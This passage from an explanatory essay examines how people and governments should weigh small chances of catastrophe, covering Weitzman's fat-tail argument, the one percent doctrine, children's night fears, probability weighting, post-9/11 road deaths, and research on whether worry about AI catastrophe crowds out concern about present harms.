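| 40 | About 1 trillion | 1 in 2.6 million | About 430,000 | Below 10⁻³³⁵ |

With the thin tail, the worst disasters add almost nothing to the expected loss, but with the fat tail they add more and more, so the total grows forever. Taken literally, the theorem implies that we should give up almost everything we have to reduce such a danger slightly. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He suggested capping the harm, and warned that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap.

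William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, people must be so averse to losses that they would pay any amount to avoid a tiny chance of zero consumption, and society must be unable to notice the disaster coming and change course in time. He warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety", because the same reasoning applies to many other dangers about which there is little data.

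The condition about unlimited harm is the easiest to reject. People cross roads to buy a newspaper, so they don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. But rejecting it brings back Weitzman's warning. In the example, if no disaster can do more harm than about 1 million, the total expected loss is about 60. If the limit is about 1 trillion, the total is about 6.5 million. Nordhaus is right that the loss need not be infinite, but an estimate that changes by a factor of 100,000 with the choice of limit doesn't help a government much. The statistical part of Weitzman's argument still holds. When data are scarce, a bell curve with a known spread makes extreme outcomes look far too unlikely.

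None of this helps the monster, whose harm is limited to one child and whose probability doesn't depend on estimating the spread of anything.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, Dick Cheney, then the American vice president, heard a warning that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in 2006 that Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". People have since called this the one percent doctrine.

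Cheney was right that a 1 percent chance can justify a serious response. If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 500,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it means 5,000 expected deaths, and a government should work hard to prevent them. But he mistakenly treated the chance as a certainty, which makes the danger look 100 times greater than it is.

Suppose a military raid would stop the scientists but would itself kill 20,000 people. If it were certain that they were building a bomb that would kill 500,000, the raid would save a net 480,000 lives. If the chance were only 1 percent, the raid would kill 20,000 people to prevent 5,000 expected deaths. Questioning the scientists, watching them and guarding the nuclear material would all still be worthwhile, because these measures would do far less harm.

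The doctrine also contradicts itself. Suppose the raid has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The government must treat the war as a certainty too, so it must both launch the raid and call it off. And if its spies report 50 suspected plots, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack, it must prepare for 50 certain attacks, although it should expect only half an attack on average.

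The philosopher Simon Caney makes a similar argument about climate change. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, if one policy could plausibly violate people's basic rights and another could not, we must choose the second, however unlikely the violation is. This treats a plausible harm as if it were certain, as Cheney did. Caney's version is much more defensible because it applies only when the alternative puts nobody's rights at risk. He thinks rich people could cut their emissions without violating anyone's rights, whereas a raid that would kill 20,000 people would clearly violate rights.

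## Is worry itself a reasonable response, and how well does it track danger?

A government can follow any of these rules for acting when the odds are unknown even if nobody in it is worried. But people who compare a danger to a monster under the bed usually think somebody is too frightened. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what worry is good for and how closely it tracks the size of a danger.

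### What children fear at night

In *Children's nighttime fears*, Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues (2001) interviewed 176 ordinary schoolchildren aged 4 to 12, and 73.3 percent reported fears at night. The children's parents thought such fears were much less common. The fears also do not fade quickly. *Sleep‐related disorders in children* reports them in 59 percent of children aged 4 to 6, 85 percent of those aged 7 to 9 and 80 percent of those aged 10 to 12.

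What children fear changes as they get older. According to *Research on Alleviating Children's Nighttime Fear Using a Digital Game*, the youngest mainly fear ghosts, monsters and nightmares, while by ages 10 to 12 these fears have declined and fears of injury and intruders have grown. But some older children still fear monsters. In *Nighttime fears in children*, Aji, Datyner and colleagues (2026) surveyed the parents of 34 Australian children aged 7 to 12 who had night fears, and half of the children worried about monsters, ghosts or other imaginary creatures.

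Almost 80 percent of the children in the 2001 study traced their fear to frightening information, and only about a quarter to a bad experience of their own. Adults also learn about asteroids from information rather than experience. Relying on what other people say is reasonable if they are well informed, but young children are poor judges of that. Live Science's *Fearful Kids Can't Separate Fantasy from Reality* describes a study in which preschoolers with night fears found it harder than other preschoolers to say whether, for example, a fairy could come to their home. This difficulty might have caused their fear, or being afraid might have made the fairy seem more real.

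Many treatments use exposure, in which the child faces the feared thing in small steps. In *Reducing the Nighttime Fears of Young Children Through a Brief Parent-Delivered Treatment*, Kopcsó, Láng and Coffman (2021) tested a storybook called *Uncle Lightfoot* on 73 Hungarian children. For five weeks, parents read the story and played games with the child, such as finding toys in the dark. Fears fell more in these families than in families on a waiting list. But the families who got the book first were those who lived near the researcher, and the parents who delivered the treatment also rated its results.

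Other trials suggest that the exact method may not matter much. In *Cognitive–behavioral versus non-directive therapy for preschoolers with severe nighttime fears*, Kahn, Ronen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 90 children to cognitive-behavioural therapy or a form of play therapy. Fears fell equally in both groups, though parents reported fewer sleep problems after cognitive-behavioural therapy. Because there was no untreated group, we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. In *The “Anti-monster Letter” as a Simple Therapeutic Tool for Reducing Night-time Fears*, Muris, Verweij and Meesters (2003) gave an "anti-monster letter" to a randomly chosen group from 142 families. The children who got it said they were less afraid, but standard questionnaires completed by their parents showed no effect.

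Exposure also works for fear of dogs, which are real, so we can't tell whether a danger is real from whether the fear of it can be calmed.

### Fitting fear and useful fear

Philosophers call an emotion **fitting** if it matches its object. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* gives the example of envy over a rival's promotion, which is fitting if the rival was promoted but not if the news was false. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* examines an account on which being dangerous means having some probability of harming something of value. Fear of the monster isn't fitting, because there is no monster. But a child whose older brother swears he has seen it may still have a good excuse for being afraid.

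Whether an emotion fits is a different question from whether it is good to feel it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have defended this distinction for more than twenty years. Olson (2023), reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains the distinction with jokes. A racist joke may be funny even though it is wrong to laugh at it, and D'Arms and Jacobson say that anyone who concludes that it can't be funny because laughing at it is wrong commits the "moralistic fallacy".

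A soldier under fire has good reason to be afraid, but if his hands shake too much to close a tourniquet, his fear may kill someone. Fear can also be useful when it is mistaken. Suppose villagers tell their children that a monster lives in the river. The monster doesn't exist, but fear of it may keep the children from drowning.

"Stop worrying, it won't help" may therefore be good advice even if the danger is real, whereas "stop worrying, there's nothing there" would be wrong.

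It is unclear how much fear fits a small chance of a huge disaster. A 1 percent chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and nobody can be 80 million times as afraid as she would be for one stranger. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* argues that the problem is much more general, because almost everybody faces so many bad and uncertain outcomes that feeling all the anxiety that fits them would ruin her life. The argument assumes that fitting emotions are required and not merely allowed. We don't usually think that someone who fails to laugh at every funny joke has made a mistake, and perhaps someone who ignores most fitting worries hasn't either. Olson also complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear how anyone finds out which emotions fit, which makes it hard to say that a given amount of fear is too much.

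### Anxiety as a reason to find out more

Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", a possible threat or challenge about which a person doesn't know enough. On his account, it works roughly like this:

1. Something in the situation suggests a threat whose size or likelihood is unclear.
2. The person feels uneasy.
3. The unease makes her more cautious and prompts her to gather information or think again.

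One of his examples is a man whose doctor recommends a care home for his mother, who has Alzheimer's disease and has always been terrified of nursing homes. The man is inclined to agree, but the decision makes him anxious, so he looks for an alternative that he would otherwise have missed. Another is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who has to decide how much of a tumour to remove when cutting too far could damage healthy brain. He stops when he starts to feel more anxious, and attributes this to experience.

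Marsh's anxiety is useful because he has done more than 400 brain operations and learned how they turned out. Nobody has comparable experience with human extinction. Anxiety about extinction can still be a good reason to investigate it, but how anxious someone feels is poor evidence of how likely it is.

Anxiety also has to stop at some point. The family who feared a snake under the bed had good reason to look once, but if one look would reveal any snake there, a second adds nothing. In *Apprehending anxiety*, Vazard and Kurth (2022) discuss the suggestion that too much anxiety about being wrong may explain some of the endless doubting in obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also acknowledge that anxious people may jump to catastrophic conclusions, which makes them worse at the inquiry that anxiety is supposed to promote.

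Kurth quotes the psychologist David Barlow, who says that moderate anxiety improves performance and cites a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. But Yerkes and Dodson gave mice electric shocks of varying strength for entering the wrong box, and did not measure anxiety. Kurth also quotes a review of research on people in situations such as exams, which found anxiety "predominantly harmful to task performance".

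### Precaution without dread

People fasten their seatbelts every day without feeling afraid. Paytas (2021), in *Be not afraid*, argues that people can want to avoid a threat without fearing it, and that a fearless person can act on her values more reliably than someone who has to overcome fear first. This is an ideal, and real people may need worry to prompt them. In a 2006 study of university employees offered a free flu vaccine, Gretchen Chapman and Elliot Coups found that worry and regret predicted who got vaccinated better than people's estimates of the risk did. This is a reason to doubt that everyone would take the same precautions if they stopped worrying, though the study doesn't prove that worry caused anyone to get the vaccine.

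Once someone has taken the precaution, the case for worry is much weaker. Suppose a homeowner has bought the 40-dollar smoke alarm and still lies awake listening for flames. If she would pay 500 dollars to avoid ten years of this, her worry costs more than twelve times as much as the alarm, and it doesn't make a fire any less likely.

### When 1 percent counts as 4

Fear and choice often fail to follow the probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between hypothetical gambles and sure amounts of money. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they described the choices with a formula for how much weight people give to a loss that has probability p:

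w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Chance of the loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 4 percent |
| 10 percent | About 17 percent |
| 50 percent | About 45 percent |
| 99 percent | About 95 percent |

The students chose as if a 1 percent chance were 4 percent, though they didn't necessarily believe it was. A person who follows Buchak's theory also gives extra weight to an unlikely disaster, but she does it on principle. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, cutting a risk from 1 percent to zero is worth about six times as much as cutting it from 50 percent to 49, although both cuts reduce the expected loss by the same amount.

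This pattern is fairly reliable for gambles with ordinary odds. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and most of the results held up, though many of the effects were smaller. But extending the formula to much rarer events is guesswork, because the students in the study considered no chances below 1 percent. The formula would weight a chance of 1 in a million as if it were about 1 in 14,000. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight.

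### Electric shocks and arsenic

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee suspected that people are even less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), they asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20. The table shows the median answers.

| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
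|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 7 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Losing 20 dollars | 1 dollar | 18 dollars |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid losing money when the loss was almost certain as when it was unlikely, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid an electric shock. Sunstein calls this insensitivity to the odds **probability neglect**. In a small survey, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer in gruesome detail, the median answer was 100 dollars whether the risk was 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. When he left out the details, the median was 25 dollars for the smaller risk and 100 dollars for the larger one.

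Feelings may not be the whole explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov pointed out in 2010 that people can easily calculate 1 percent of 20 dollars but not 1 percent of a shock. They found that people were also insensitive to probability when the outcomes were ordinary objects that aroused no strong feelings. In another experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, participants were more likely to prefer a kiss from a film star to 50 dollars when the chance of getting either was only 1 percent. But when the Many Labs 2 project repeated this with thousands of people in 2018, it found a very small effect in the opposite direction.

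The claim that strong emotion makes people ignore probability is less well supported than its popularity suggests. There is better support for the weaker claim that people respond too little to differences in probability when they imagine something unpleasant. This could explain why someone who learns that a frightening danger is a thousand times less likely than he thought may feel almost as worried as before.

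### The roads after September 2001

Fear can lead to deaths when people avoid one danger by choosing a worse one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of earlier years and estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 extra people died on the roads over the following twelve months, roughly six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

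Even travellers who expected more attacks after September 11 had little reason to avoid flying. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have become as dangerous as driving only if terrorists had carried out attacks on that scale about once a month. Travellers could see that this was unlikely without knowing the exact risk.

The number of deaths and the reason for them are less certain. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the total might have been as high as 2,300, but some people drove to avoid the new airport queues rather than out of fear. Also in 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues found that road deaths rose in the north-east, near the attacks, even though people there weren't driving more than expected. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Alejandro López-Rousseau found that people took fewer trains after the 2004 Madrid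 bombings but didn't drive more, and road deaths didn't increase. Avoiding a frightening danger is harmful only if the substitute is more dangerous, and staying at home usually isn't.

### Dangers that people learn about from experience

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment read the odds on a screen. In ordinary life, people often have to learn the odds from past events, and then they tend to make the opposite mistake.

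In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds with people who learned about them by sampling. In one problem, people could either lose 3 units for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent chose the sure loss. The others pressed buttons to sample each option as often as they liked before choosing, and only 28 percent of them chose the sure loss.

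The main reason is that people drew few samples, typically about 15 in total, or seven or eight from each option. Somebody who draws seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss. His choice may be reasonable given what he saw, but he stopped looking too early. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 70,000 such choices and confirmed that small samples cause most of the gap. A smaller gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicts.

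Homeowners behave much the same way. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of Americans with flood insurance rises by about 9 percent in communities that have just flooded, then falls back over the next decade or so. One flood changes the long-run risk very little, so most of those who bought insurance were probably responding to how recently they had seen a flood.

This makes it hard to predict how people, even neighbours, will react to a catastrophe that has never happened. Those who rely on experience may ignore it because they have never seen it happen, while those who read a vivid description with a probability attached may give it far too much weight.

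### Nothing or too much

Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey observed this split in the laboratory in 1993. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of loss was 1 percent, some bid nothing, while others bid several times the expected loss.

The average of such bids is misleading. If half of a group would pay nothing to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 100 dollars and the other half would pay 8 dollars, the average is 4 dollars. That looks like a mild, general tendency to worry too much, but nobody in the group has it. A campaign to calm everyone down would help only the second half, because the first half already does nothing.

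It is still unclear whether people buy too little insurance against some disasters because those disasters are rare. Susan Laury and colleagues (2009) varied the probability of a loss while keeping the expected loss the same, and people bought more insurance against the rarer, larger losses. If this pattern holds generally, homeowners who go without flood insurance may have other reasons, such as its price or the hope that the government will pay for the damage.

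### One pill in a billion

Some people seem unwilling to accept any chance of death, however small. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses a 1998 experiment in which people imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one pill at random from a pile of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half of them refused the offer.

If a life is worth 10 million dollars, the expected cost of taking the pill is one cent. A person who considered only expected money would refuse only if she valued her life at more than 220 trillion dollars. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that a strong aversion to risk could explain a refusal without such an absurd value. But some participants, in 1998 and again in 2009, said they would refuse no matter how many pills were in the pile. Expected utility can't explain that if they value the money at all, because a large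 enough pile makes the offer arbitrarily close to a free 220,000 dollars.

Blasco and Chichilnisky prefer a theory in which the worst outcome always keeps a fixed share of the weight, however unlikely it is. If a life is worth 3 million dollars, anyone who gives death more than about 7 percent of the weight will always refuse the pill. The theory describes people's answers but doesn't show that they are reasonable. A woman with a 1 in 500 chance of dying this year runs a one-in-a-billion risk of death about every 16 seconds, with or without the pill. Since death is also the worst outcome if she refuses, giving it a fixed weight gives her no reason to refuse.

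The experiment is also weak evidence about what people would do. Nobody swallowed a pill or received any money, and Blasco and Chichilnisky don't report how many people took part. Chichilnisky helped write up the original experiments and invented the theory they are meant to support. Some of those who refused may have doubted that only one pill was deadly, or disliked the idea of taking money for a risk of death. Even so, many parents might answer "never, at any odds" if their child's life were at stake, though a parent who followed that rule could never put the child in a car.

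### Does one worry crowd out another?

People sometimes object to worrying about a remote danger because they think it distracts from nearer ones. Psychologists call the underlying idea the **finite pool of worry**. It holds that a person can only worry so much, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about others.

The Covid pandemic was a good test of whether worry about one threat crowds out worry about another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019, and asked the same people again in June 2020. Their concern hardly changed. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who worried more about Covid also tended to worry more about climate change. That could be because some people are anxious by temperament, so it doesn't rule out that worrying about Covid made each person worry a little less about the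 climate. Sisco and colleagues also found that public attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose.

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often object that they distract from harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, readers worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

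These experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, and reading them for years might have a different effect. They also measured concern rather than the use of time or money, which really are limited. A parliament that spends its last sitting day on one danger can't spend it on another, even if every voter is worried about both.
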